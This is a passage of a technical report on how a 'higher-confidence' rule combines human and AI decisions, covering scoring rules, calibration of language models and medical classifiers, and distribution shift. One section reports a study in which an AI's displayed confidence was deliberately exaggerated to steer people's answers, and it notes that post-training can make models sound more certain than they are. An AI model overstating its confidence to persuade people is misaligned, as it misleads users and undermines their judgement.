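The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when r equals p. Reporting honestly therefore gives the lowest expected penalty, and a scoring rule with this property is called "proper". The table shows the penalties for someone who is really 70% sure.

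| Reported confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Some payments for accuracy lack this property. In the experiment by Pescetelli and colleagues, people bet between 20 pence and £1, winning that amount if they were right and losing it if they were wrong. Someone who is 70% sure would gain 8 pence on average from the smallest bet and 40 pence from the largest. A person who cared only about average winnings would bet £1 whenever they were more than 50% sure, so the size of the bet would not show how far above 50% their confidence was. But people bet less when the evidence was weaker, perhaps because they disliked the risk of losing or felt they should bet less.

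The Brier score works only if people care only about the score. Suppose a clinic pays £10 per case, minus £10 times the Brier penalty. A clinician who is 70% sure knows that the model usually reports 85%, so reporting 86% would usually win a disagreement. Doing so lowers the expected payment by only 26 pence, so anyone who values winning more than that will exaggerate. This loss grows with the square of the exaggeration, so it is tiny when the exaggeration is small.

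If the clinician expects a disagreement but doesn't know the model's confidence, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%, each point added to the clinician's stated confidence raises their chance of winning by 2 percentage points. A clinician who values winning at £1 then does best by reporting a confidence 10 points above their honest one. The clinic could raise the payments, but it may struggle to match what a professional reputation is worth.

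Clinicians may also exaggerate for the patient's sake. A clinician who thinks missing a melanoma is far worse than removing a harmless mole has a reason to report "melanoma" with more confidence than they feel. This could lead to a better decision, because the rule ignores the difference in harm. But it would make the reported confidence useless for estimating how often the clinician is right.

Another option is to pay people for the accuracy of the joint decision. They then gain nothing from having a wrong answer chosen, but this still doesn't always reward honesty. If a partner reports 95% on everything and is right only 80% of the time, a person who is 85% sure should report 96% to maximize their expected pay, because an honest report would lead to the partner's less reliable answer being chosen. If the AI is calibrated and the favourable conditions described earlier hold, honest reports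 also give the most accurate joint decisions.

### Matching a partner's confidence

People adjust the confidence they report when the more confident decision is the one chosen. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung (2025) tested this in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, with 29 participants in one experiment and 59 in another. Each participant did visual tasks with two simulated partners, one habitually overconfident and one habitually underconfident. Both partners were right 80% of the time, and the researchers told participants that the partners were about as good at the tasks as the participants themselves.

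In one session, the more confident partner's answer became the joint answer, participants earned money when it was right, and they learned the correct answer every time. In the other, they saw the partner's answer and confidence but made no joint decision and received no feedback. On a third of trials, they could ask to see an easier version of the image before making a final choice. People seek more information when they feel unsure, so the researchers used these requests to gauge private confidence.

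Participants' stated confidence moved towards their partner's in both sessions. In the session without feedback or a joint decision, their requests for information also changed, which suggests that how sure they felt had changed too. In the session with the rule, their requests did not change, so they felt as sure as before but reported a different number. The sessions differed in both feedback and the rule, so the experiments can't show how much each contributed.

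Matching a partner's confidence can be honest and harmless. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) point out in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* that a habitually more confident partner may otherwise dominate decisions without being more accurate. They describe an earlier experiment in which a computer chose the more confident person's decision in each pair. Matching gave the greatest accuracy when partners had similar ability. The gains were smaller when their abilities differed, because matching hid who was more likely to be right.

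When a person is paired with an AI, only the person adapts their stated confidence to the other's. A clinician who learns that the model usually reports 95% may start reporting 95% too, regardless of their own accuracy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that participants under the higher-confidence rule might have raised their confidence to get their answers chosen, and that their experiment couldn't separate this from ordinary drift. A clinic that uses past cases to correct a doctor's confidence scale would therefore need cases from after the rule took effect, and would need to recheck the correction when it changes the model.

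### Estimating instead of asking

A clinic could avoid these problems by not asking people how sure they are. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, instead estimate how likely a person is to be right from the way that person makes decisions. They tried this after a small study found no significant relationship between people's stated confidence and their accuracy at predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The method has four steps:

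1. The person answers 20 cases alone.
2. A program fits a decision tree to the answers and turns it into rules, such as "over 30 with more than 13 years of education: above $50,000".
3. The person corrects any rules that don't match how they decide.
4. For each new case, the program finds the 10 most similar cases in a large set with known outcomes, and checks how often the rules would get them right.

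More similar cases count for more. Each has a weight w = 2 / (2 + distance), where the distance measures how much its recorded details differ from those of the new case. The estimate is the average over the 10 cases of

w × (1 if the rules are right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − w) × 0.5

If all 10 cases are at a distance of 0.5, for example, w is 0.8. A person whose rules get 8 of them right then has an estimated 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74% chance of being right. This person would override an AI at 70% confidence but not one at 80%. If the 10 cases were very distant, the estimate would fall towards 50%.

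Ma and colleagues first tested the method on 30 people, who each answered another 20 cases. The rules predicted 80.7% of their answers, compared with 77.5% before people had corrected the rules, a difference that could be due to chance. When either the person or the AI was right, but not both, comparing the estimate with the AI's confidence identified the right one 76.4% of the time. Trusting the AI only when its confidence was above 70% identified the right one 66.7% of the time.

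They then ran a larger experiment with 293 people, in which the AI was right on 70% of cases and people made the final decision. People working alone were right 72.1% of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer and confidence did no better, at 72.0%. Three other groups received help based on the estimates:

- **Both estimates displayed:** 75.8%.
- **The person answers first when their estimate is higher, and otherwise sees the AI's answer immediately:** 76.7%.
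- **The AI's answer hidden when the person's estimate is higher:** 75.4%.

Only the 76.7% result was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence alone. The gains were modest partly because people didn't always use the estimates. About a quarter of those who saw both said they ignored them.

An automatic rule might have raised accuracy more. Based on the accuracy of people who worked alone, a person and the AI would have disagreed on about 30% of cases and both been right on about 56%. Settling 76.4% of the disagreements correctly would bring overall accuracy to about 79%. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two groups of people. All participants also judged the same 20 test cases, which the researchers had chosen so that people and the AI would be about equally accurate and the AI's confidence would be calibrated.

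The method needs only 20 answers from each person, and the clinic doesn't have to know whether they were right. But it needs a large collection of similar cases with known outcomes. Ma and colleagues had about 34,000, each described by the same five details, such as age and occupation. They warn that simple rules may not suit images or text, and they don't know whether the method can model experts well. People may also change how they decide as they gain experience, in which case the clinic would have to repeat the exercise.

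The estimate also leaves out anything the person notices that isn't in the record. A dermatologist who learns from a patient that a mole has recently changed may have good reason to be more confident, but the program would give the same estimate as for any mole with the same record. Ma and colleagues compared their method with a threshold on the AI's confidence, not with the higher-confidence rule using people's own reports. When people have useful information that isn't in the record, their stated confidence could still be the better guide once the clinic has corrected for each person's habits.

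## How well does a model's confidence track being right?

Most current models are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, so their confidence is of some use in choosing between a human decision and an AI decision. But a model's confidence can be far above or below its accuracy, and it depends on how the institution obtains it.

### Where the number comes from

An image classifier computes a score for each possible label. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the confidences add up to 100%. If a mole scores 2.0 for "melanoma" and 0.3 for "harmless", the powers are 7.39 and 1.35, and the confidence in melanoma is 7.39/8.74, or 85%. This calculation doesn't ensure that the classifier is right 85% of the time when its confidence is 85%. If further training doubled both scores, the classifier would still answer "melanoma",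 but its confidence would be 97%.

Some earlier classifiers were severely overconfident and others were well calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, attribute the difference to how developers trained them. Developers cared mainly about how many images a classifier got wrong, so they often kept training even as its probabilities got worse.

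A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because the probability of a single answer is split among different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

Token probability also becomes much less useful when a model writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model states it, so the probability mostly reflects whether the answer fits the reasoning. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that this probability was extremely close to 100% in almost all sampled outputs, right or wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran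 the same small model with its reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning off, a higher answer probability meant the answer was more likely to be right, but with reasoning on, it meant the answer was less likely to be right.

Another method, which Jain and colleagues used in fact-checking, is to sample many answers from the model with some randomness and use the share that agree. This share measures how consistent the model is. With only ten samples, it is also imprecise. If the true share is 70%, the observed share will typically be off by about 14 points.

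This method fails worst when the model repeats the same error every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer. The model's confidence is then 100%, and more samples won't reveal the error. Agreement can also understate accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when some models reasoned through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even when its lead was small. If six samples out of ten agree and the other four give four different answers, the answer shared by the six may well be right far more than 60% of the time.

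Agreement among a model's sampled answers is therefore most informative when its wrong answers differ from one another, and reasoning makes them more alike. In all ten comparisons in Althoubi's experiment, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 30% to 49%. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, but the remaining errors were harder to detect from disagreement among samples.

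The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. It may answer with a number, such as 85%, or a phrase, such as "somewhat high", which someone must then convert to a number. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) spaces seven phrases evenly from 0 to 100%, so "somewhat high" becomes 67%. A different spacing could change whether the human's or the AI's decision is chosen. Either way, the model generates its answer like any other text, and the stated confidence may not match how often the model is right.

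The confidence a model states also depends on whether an answer is presented as its own or the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open-weight models the same answers both ways. When the models gave their confidence as a percentage, it was 18 points higher on average for answers presented as their own. When they used phrases instead, the difference was 27 points. Presenting the answer as the user's generally improved calibration.

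### Calculating the calibration error

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open geometry problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. They excluded 13 problems that were already solved or badly stated. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87.

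| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Gap | Problems × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) | 0.477 | 20.0 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) | 0.568 | 10.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) | 0.548 | 9.3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) | 0.450 | 3.6 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 (0%) | 0.900 | 0.9 |

The last column adds up to 44.6, and dividing that by 87 gives an expected calibration error of 51.3 points. Because the model was overconfident in every group, this equals its average stated probability (61.7%) minus its success rate (10.3%), apart from rounding.

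The probabilities were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71, so a mathematician could use them to decide which problem to give the model first. But the higher-confidence rule would choose the model at 80% over a colleague at a well-calibrated 60%, even though the model solved only 3 of the 8 problems it rated between 80% and 89%.

This test was unusually hard because the model chose problems that nobody had solved and predicted whether it would find an answer, rather than judging one it had already given. Its confidence in ordinary answers may be much better calibrated.

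A small test tends to make a well-calibrated model look worse than it is. In a group of 20 answers at 70% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 8 points between its confidence and its accuracy, just by chance.

### Recent results

The best commercial models do much better on ordinary questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and asked for a percentage confidence in each answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, particular words in well-known books, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The table shows some of the results.

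| Party | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 6.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 14.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 points |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 5.3 points |

Chance could account for several points of these errors, so the differences among the top three models mean little. The gap between them and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is far too large to be due to chance. Flash-Lite reported either about 25% or more than 80% confidence on nearly every question, and its accuracy hardly varied with its confidence. If it were paired with the volunteer, the rule would choose its answer in many disagreements where the volunteer was more likely to be right. Flash-Lite was also one of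 the newest Google models in the test, so an institution can't assume that a newer model will be better calibrated.

On the unknowable questions, however, models were underconfident. They tended to report 25% confidence, the rate for blind guessing, but were right considerably more often. The rule would therefore assign those questions to almost any human partner, even one who was only guessing but reported 40%.

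Discrimination varies just as much, even within one model. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured it in 33 models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.82 on applied subjects but only 0.54 on formal ones, such as mathematics. It answered 84% of the formal questions correctly, but its confidence barely distinguished those answers from the wrong ones, as with GPT-5-mini on the transcripts of suspicious behaviour. An overall AUROC would hide this difference between subjects, so an institution needs to test a model on the kind of question the model will face. Even then, calibration may not carry over to new cases.

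More accurate models do not always discriminate better between their right and wrong answers. In a test of medical reasoning, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.87 for GPT-4.1 nano, which was right 94.4% of the time, and 0.79 for GPT-4.1 mini, which was right 96.3% of the time. But the benchmark had only 135 trials, so each figure rests on fewer than eight errors. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC could not be calculated. An institution therefore needs more cases to test whether a more accurate model's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

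Agreement between a model's samples was a poor guide to correctness on hard science questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 students each drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On 77% of the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, but the model was slightly more accurate.

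GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, but Ding found a similar pattern in a small check of newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where it reached that level. Some of the science questions may have had the wrong answer marked as correct, which would make all the models look worse.

Using a second model as a check does not fully solve the problem. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as Ding expected by chance.

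Ding compared sampled agreement with stated confidence on 50 of the science questions and found neither clearly better. An institution would have to test both on its own cases.

### What post-training does

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Nakkiran and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how much its sampled answers agreed. They found that both small and large base models were well calibrated when they answered directly.

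Their explanation is that training to predict text penalises miscalibration. Suppose 70% of a model's samples give the same answer on a certain kind of question, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could predict text better by giving that answer a slightly lower probability, so training should remove the excess. This works only if the model can tell from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer. A model that has to reason before answering usually can't, and calibration on mathematics problems was poor when the base models reasoned first.

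Much post-training rewards good answers instead of accurate predictions, so it no longer trains the model to match its probabilities to how often it is right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open-weight models before and after post-training on MMLU, using the token probabilities for all four options. On average, accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but expected calibration error rose from 6 to 22 points.

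The way developers score models may also encourage overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. On those benchmarks, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know."

Post-training doesn't make good calibration impossible, since the commercial models in *ConfidenceBench* had been through it too. *ConfidenceBench* measured the percentages that models state, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' 22-point figure comes from token probabilities in smaller models, so the results can't be compared directly. They still suggest that an institution using a commercial model should at least test the model's stated confidence before turning to other methods.

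Some benchmarks now penalise wrong guesses. The firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, when it fails to answer correctly. In autumn 2026, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate in the firm's *All evaluations*, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%.

The guessing rate doesn't measure calibration. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test. It is 100% confident on 50 and gets them all right, and 20% confident on the other 50 and gets 10 right. It never declines a question it can't answer correctly, so its guessing rate is 100%, but it is perfectly calibrated. Another model answers 62 questions, gets 60 right and declines the other 38. Its guessing rate is only 5%, but if it reports 60% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is 37 points. If the more confident side decides,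 the second model would often be overruled when it is more likely to be right. An institution would also need a rule for when a model declines to answer, such as letting the human's answer stand.

### When a less accurate model is the better partner

An institution choosing a model for the rule should consider how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, as well as its accuracy. Suppose a calibrated clinician is 70% sure on every case. One model is right in 75 of 100 cases and reports 75% confidence on all of them, so the rule always uses its decision and the pair gets 75 right. Another model is right in only 66 cases, but it reports 90% confidence on 40 cases (36 right) and 50% on the other 60 (30 right). The rule uses this model's decision on the 40 and the clinician's on the 60. The clinician gets 42 of those 60 right, so the pair gets 78 right in total.

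Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, derive a general formula for this. If the human is right with probability h on every case and the AI with probability a, the accuracy of the pair is

h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

with r = [logit(h) − logit(a)] / d − d/2

Here, d is the difference between the AI's average confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, in standard deviations. The AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The function logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

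Suppose the human is right 70% of the time and the AI 65%, and the AI's confidence has an AUROC of 0.90. Then d is 1.81 and r is −0.78. With the best cut-off, the human decides 22% of the cases the AI has right and 85% of those it has wrong, or about 44 cases in 100. The human gets 30.7 of these right and the AI gets 50.9 of the other 56 right, so the pair is right 81.6% of the time. The table gives the pair's accuracy with the same human and other AIs.

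| AI's AUROC | AI right 65% of the time | AI right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 71.2% | 76.0% |
| 0.75 | 75.8% | 80.1% |
| 0.90 | 81.6% | 85.3% |

An AI that is right 65% of the time with an AUROC of 0.90 is better to pair with a person than one that is right 75% of the time with an AUROC of 0.75.

The formula assumes that the human is calibrated and equally confident on every case, although Li and Steyvers also give a version in which the human's confidence varies. It also assumes that the AI's confidence, measured in log-odds, follows two normal distributions with the same spread, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. Whoever combines the answers must know how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. The higher-confidence rule doesn't use this information, so it achieves these results only if the AI is calibrated too.

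The most doubtful assumption is that the human does equally well whether the AI is sure or unsure. In the clinician example, suppose the model's 60 uncertain cases are hard for people too, so the clinician gets 33 of them right and 37 of the other 40. The clinician is still calibrated, with 70 right overall, but the pair now gets only 69 right, 36 from the model and 33 from the clinician. That is worse than the clinician alone or the clinician paired with the model that always reports 75%.

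Li and Steyvers tested the theory on noisy photographs by pairing people with image classifiers. They replaced each party's confidence with its accuracy at that level of confidence, then used the decision of the party with the higher accuracy. Pairs were more accurate when the AI had better discrimination, but the effect was about half as strong as the theory predicted. They calculated the accuracy levels from the same images they tested on, which probably made the pairs look somewhat more accurate than they would be on new images.

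*Beyond Accuracy*, by the same researchers, tests the idea with people making the final decision. The 110 participants judged which colour of dot was most common in an animation, and were right about 55% of the time before seeing an AI's answer and confidence. When the AI was right 66% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.50, participants' final accuracy was 67%. With the same AI accuracy and an AUROC of 0.89, their final accuracy was 73%. It was 78% with an AI that was right only 55% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.99.

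That last result is close to the best that could be expected. Participants got 57% of cases right overall before seeing the AI's answer. If the AI is right on 55% of cases and participants get 57% of the rest right, choosing the correct answer whenever either one has it gives about 81% accuracy. But an AUROC of 0.99 is far above the 0.54 to 0.92 measured in the language models discussed here, so a real model is unlikely to make up for low accuracy as much.

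### Confidence tuned to persuade

Showing people an AI's real chance of being right may not lead to the best decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made better final decisions when the researchers exaggerated the AI's confidence. Participants judged paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and people's incomes, then saw advice and could change their answers. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 7.4 points.

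Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model of how people respond to advice, used it to find the distortion that would most improve people's final answers, and then tested it on new participants. In a follow-up in Britain, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher with exaggerated advice than with honest advice for paintings, and 1.7 points higher for cities. The exaggeration helped because people had been giving too little weight to advice that was usually better than their own judgement. The researchers acknowledge that the method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use.

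An institution shouldn't use such a number in the higher-confidence rule. The distortion multiplies the log-odds of the AI's answer by one constant and adds another. If it only adds 1, an original confidence of 60% is displayed as 80%, because its log-odds rise from 0.41 to 1.41. A clinician who is 75% sure of the opposite answer might reasonably stay with it, but the rule would choose the AI's answer because 80% is higher than 75%. If the clinician's 75% and the AI's original 60% are both calibrated, and the other favourable conditions hold, the clinician's answer has a 67% chance of being right.

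The distortion leaves the AUROC unchanged, just as rescaling a person's ratings does, so it would show up in a test of calibration but not in one of discrimination.

Ordinary post-training may unintentionally have a similar effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that the reward models used in post-training, which score a language model's answers, often favour confident responses whether or not they are right. A model trained this way may learn to sound more certain than its accuracy justifies. If an institution adjusts a model's confidence to influence its staff, it should also keep the original number, check it against known outcomes, and use only that number in the rule.

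## What happens to the rule when the cases change?

A model's confidence can be accurate on the cases its developers tested but badly wrong at another hospital. This can happen because of a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained or calibrated on and those it is used on. The higher-confidence rule does not protect against such shifts, because it includes no check on whether the human's or the model's confidence is still accurate.

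### Three kinds of change

A new scanner, hospital or style of writing changes the inputs but may not change what they mean. If it doesn't, a given pattern on an X-ray is as likely as before to be a tumour. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out that a powerful model may cope with this kind of change if it has learned the true relation between inputs and outcomes. If it has learned a shortcut that worked only on the original images, its scores can be too high or too low.

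The base rate changes when, for example, a model built in a specialist clinic moves to general screening. If the condition looks the same in both places, the odds implied by every score are wrong by the same factor, and a simple calculation can correct them.

A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is harder to spot. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes a model that predicts which patients will have a long hospital stay after repair of the aorta, the body's main artery. Its predictions were accurate at the original hospital. At another, the odds of a long stay were about five times as high as the model predicted, so a predicted risk of 20% corresponded to a real risk of about 56%. The study suggests that care, discharge policies or referrals differed between the hospitals. If one hospital keeps its patients longer, identical patients will have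 different lengths of stay, and their records won't contain the reason.

### What an overconfident model does to the rule

Suppose a model and a human each answer a question with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. The model is 90% confident and the human is 80% confident. At the original site, the model is right 90% of the time and the human 80%. At a new site, the model is still 90% confident but is right only 70% of the time, while the human's confidence and accuracy are both still 80%. The table shows what happens in 100 such cases at each site.

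| | Original site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 56 |
| Only the model right | 18 | 14 |
| Only the human right | 8 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 6 |

At the original site, the human and the model disagree on 26 cases, and the model is right in 18 of them (69%). At the new site, they disagree on 38, and the model is right in 14 (37%). The rule picks the model every time at both sites, so the rule's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. At the new site, the human alone would be right 80% of the time.

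A drop of this size is realistic. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist treatment with radioactive iodine. The model still ranked patients from another region well by risk, with an area under the curve (AUC) of nearly 0.90. This AUC measures how well scores separate patients with the condition from those without it, whereas the AUROC used so far measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. But the predicted probabilities were far too extreme. The calibration slope was 0.304, when it should be 1. If the slope were the only error, a stated probability of 90% would correspond to an actual one of 66%.

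The rule can still work after the same drop if the human gets worse too. If the answers the human gave with 80% confidence were right only 65% of the time at the new site, the model would be right in 56% of the disagreements, and following it would still be the better choice.

### Correcting for a new base rate

When only the base rate has changed, the corrected odds that the condition is present are

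new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose a model built at a base rate of 50% gives a case a score of 80%, and the new base rate is 5%. The base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/19, so the odds for the case fall from 4 to 4/19, a probability of about 17%. The model's answer changes from "yes, 80%" to "no, 83%".

Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose the model gives this score to 40% of patients with the condition and 10% of those without it. Among 1,000 patients at the old base rate of 50%, 200 with the condition and 50 without it get the score, so 80% of the patients with that score have the condition. At the new base rate of 5%, 20 with the condition and 95 without it get the score, so 17% have the condition.

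The calculation is valid if the original scores were calibrated, the institution knows the new base rate, and patients with and without the condition each look the same as before. It also works when developers included extra examples of a rare condition in the training data. It fails if, for example, the new hospital sees the disease at an earlier stage, when the signs are fainter.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) tested adjustments on 30 medical image tasks, using an estimate of the new base rate. These adjustments led to better decisions than current practice and required no newly labelled cases. But *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification* (2025) found that correcting for the base rate did not always help with images of cells.

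A hospital that has outcomes for some of its patients can estimate the factor directly. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* did this for a model that predicts coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. Aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of patients in one Chinese city and 9.7% in another. If nothing else differed, a 10% risk in the first city would correspond to a 33% risk in the second.

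However, correcting the model's score can make the higher-confidence rule worse. When the two parties' evidence is independent, the new base rate should enter the comparison only once. Suppose the model's score is again 80%, and the human answers "no, 75%". If the human still judges as though half of all patients had the condition, the patient's real chance of having it is 7%. The clinic should then use the corrected score, which makes both answers no. But if the human has already allowed for the 5% base rate, the real chance is 57%, and the rule gives the right answer only with the uncorrected 80%. An institution therefore needs to know whether its staff have already adjusted to the new base rate.

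### How much calibration suffers

In the classic test of calibration under shift, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. They also scrambled a growing share of the details in records used to predict clicks on online ads. The table shows the expected calibration error, in percentage points, for a single network, the same kind of network recalibrated on ordinary cases, and the average of ten networks. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the altered test sets reached or exceeded.

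| Test | Single network | Recalibrated | Ten averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Small photographs, upper quartile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| Large photographs, median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Large photographs, upper quartile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 |
| Advertisements, median | 9.7 | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| Advertisements, upper quartile | 13.5 | 14.9 | 14.1 |

Recalibration on ordinary cases still helped with distorted photographs, but much less when the distortion was severe. It made the advertisement predictions slightly worse. Ovadia and colleagues also tested networks that identify bacteria from their DNA, and included kinds of bacteria the networks had never seen. Even with the best method, answers given with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

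Those networks are old and most of the distortions were artificial, but recent medical studies have found similar problems when models are tested on real data from a different hospital. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to detect collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs, using 191,027 chest X-rays from one hospital system. When they tested the networks on about 1,800 X-rays from another system, AUC fell by 7 to 13 points.

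Zhang and colleagues then recalibrated the networks using 202 X-rays from the original system. They used temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The table shows the results at the new hospital system before and after recalibration.

| Network and condition | Expected calibration error | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
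| ResNet, collapsed lung | 2.2 → 2.8 points | 83% → 86% |
| ResNet, fluid | 18.1 → 18.1 points | 72% → 76% |
| DenseNet, collapsed lung | 4.9 → 4.6 points | 79% → 82% |
| DenseNet, fluid | 10.0 → 10.5 points | 70% → 74% |

The networks had been underconfident on the 202 original X-rays, so recalibration raised their confidence in all their answers, including wrong ones at the new hospitals. The overall calibration error hardly changed because confidence in right answers rose too. But a rise of a few points can still change which decision the rule picks. If a clinician was 75% sure, the rule would reject a network's wrong answer at 72% confidence but choose it at 76%.

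The low calibration errors for collapsed lungs are also less reassuring than they look. The condition is fairly rare, so most answers are probably a confident, correct "no", which keeps the average error small. When the answers were wrong, their average confidence was still about 80%.

DenseNet seems to have learned a shortcut. In 15 of its 18 most confident correct detections of a collapsed lung, it relied mainly on the upper right of the chest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of the original patients had a lung collapse there after doctors inserted a tube into a vein. The network relied on the same area in all eight of its most confident false alarms at the new hospitals. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from a few images, but it shows how a model can be confident for a reason that no longer applies.

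Choosing the model or method with the best calibration on familiar data may not help when the cases change. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) ran 1,638 tests with retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. They ranked seven calibration methods on familiar data and again on data from elsewhere. Across 30 comparisons, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.06, so a method's rank on familiar data was almost no guide to its rank elsewhere. With one way of adapting a model to retinal photographs, the calibration error on one collection was 5 points when the training photographs came from that collection and 24 points when they came from another. Accuracy fell from 87% to 48%.

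Some methods improve calibration when the cases change. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on real changes, such as different scanners and ways of staining tissue. Models that started from a large pretrained network were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and averaging several models improved calibration further. Adding some unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the cases used for recalibration also helped single models, but it often made their calibration worse on familiar cases. Under the higher-confidence rule, a clinic using this method would therefore sometimes overrule a model that was right.

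A language model's confidence can also become less reliable when the subject changes. *Predictive metacognition* tested models, some of them fine-tuned to monitor their own answers, on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions and on everyday reasoning questions. All the models were more accurate on the everyday questions but had a larger calibration error. An institution therefore can't assume that a model's confidence will be reliable on new cases just because the model is more accurate on them.

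Some programs estimate a language model's confidence from its internal activity. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that these estimates carried over fairly well to new questions in the same field, but not consistently to a different field, such as from factual knowledge to mathematics. Training can make a model's confidence more reliable in other fields. In *CALIBER* (2026), models trained on mathematics to state their confidence both before and after reasoning had lower calibration errors on science and trivia questions than models trained to state it once.

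Updating the model is also a change, even if the cases stay the same. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate program to estimate a language model's confidence, then used it with versions of the model from other stages of training. The program's AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.89, and its calibration error between 9 and 12 points. The results were less consistent when further training had made larger changes to how the model reasoned.

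### Does human confidence hold up better?

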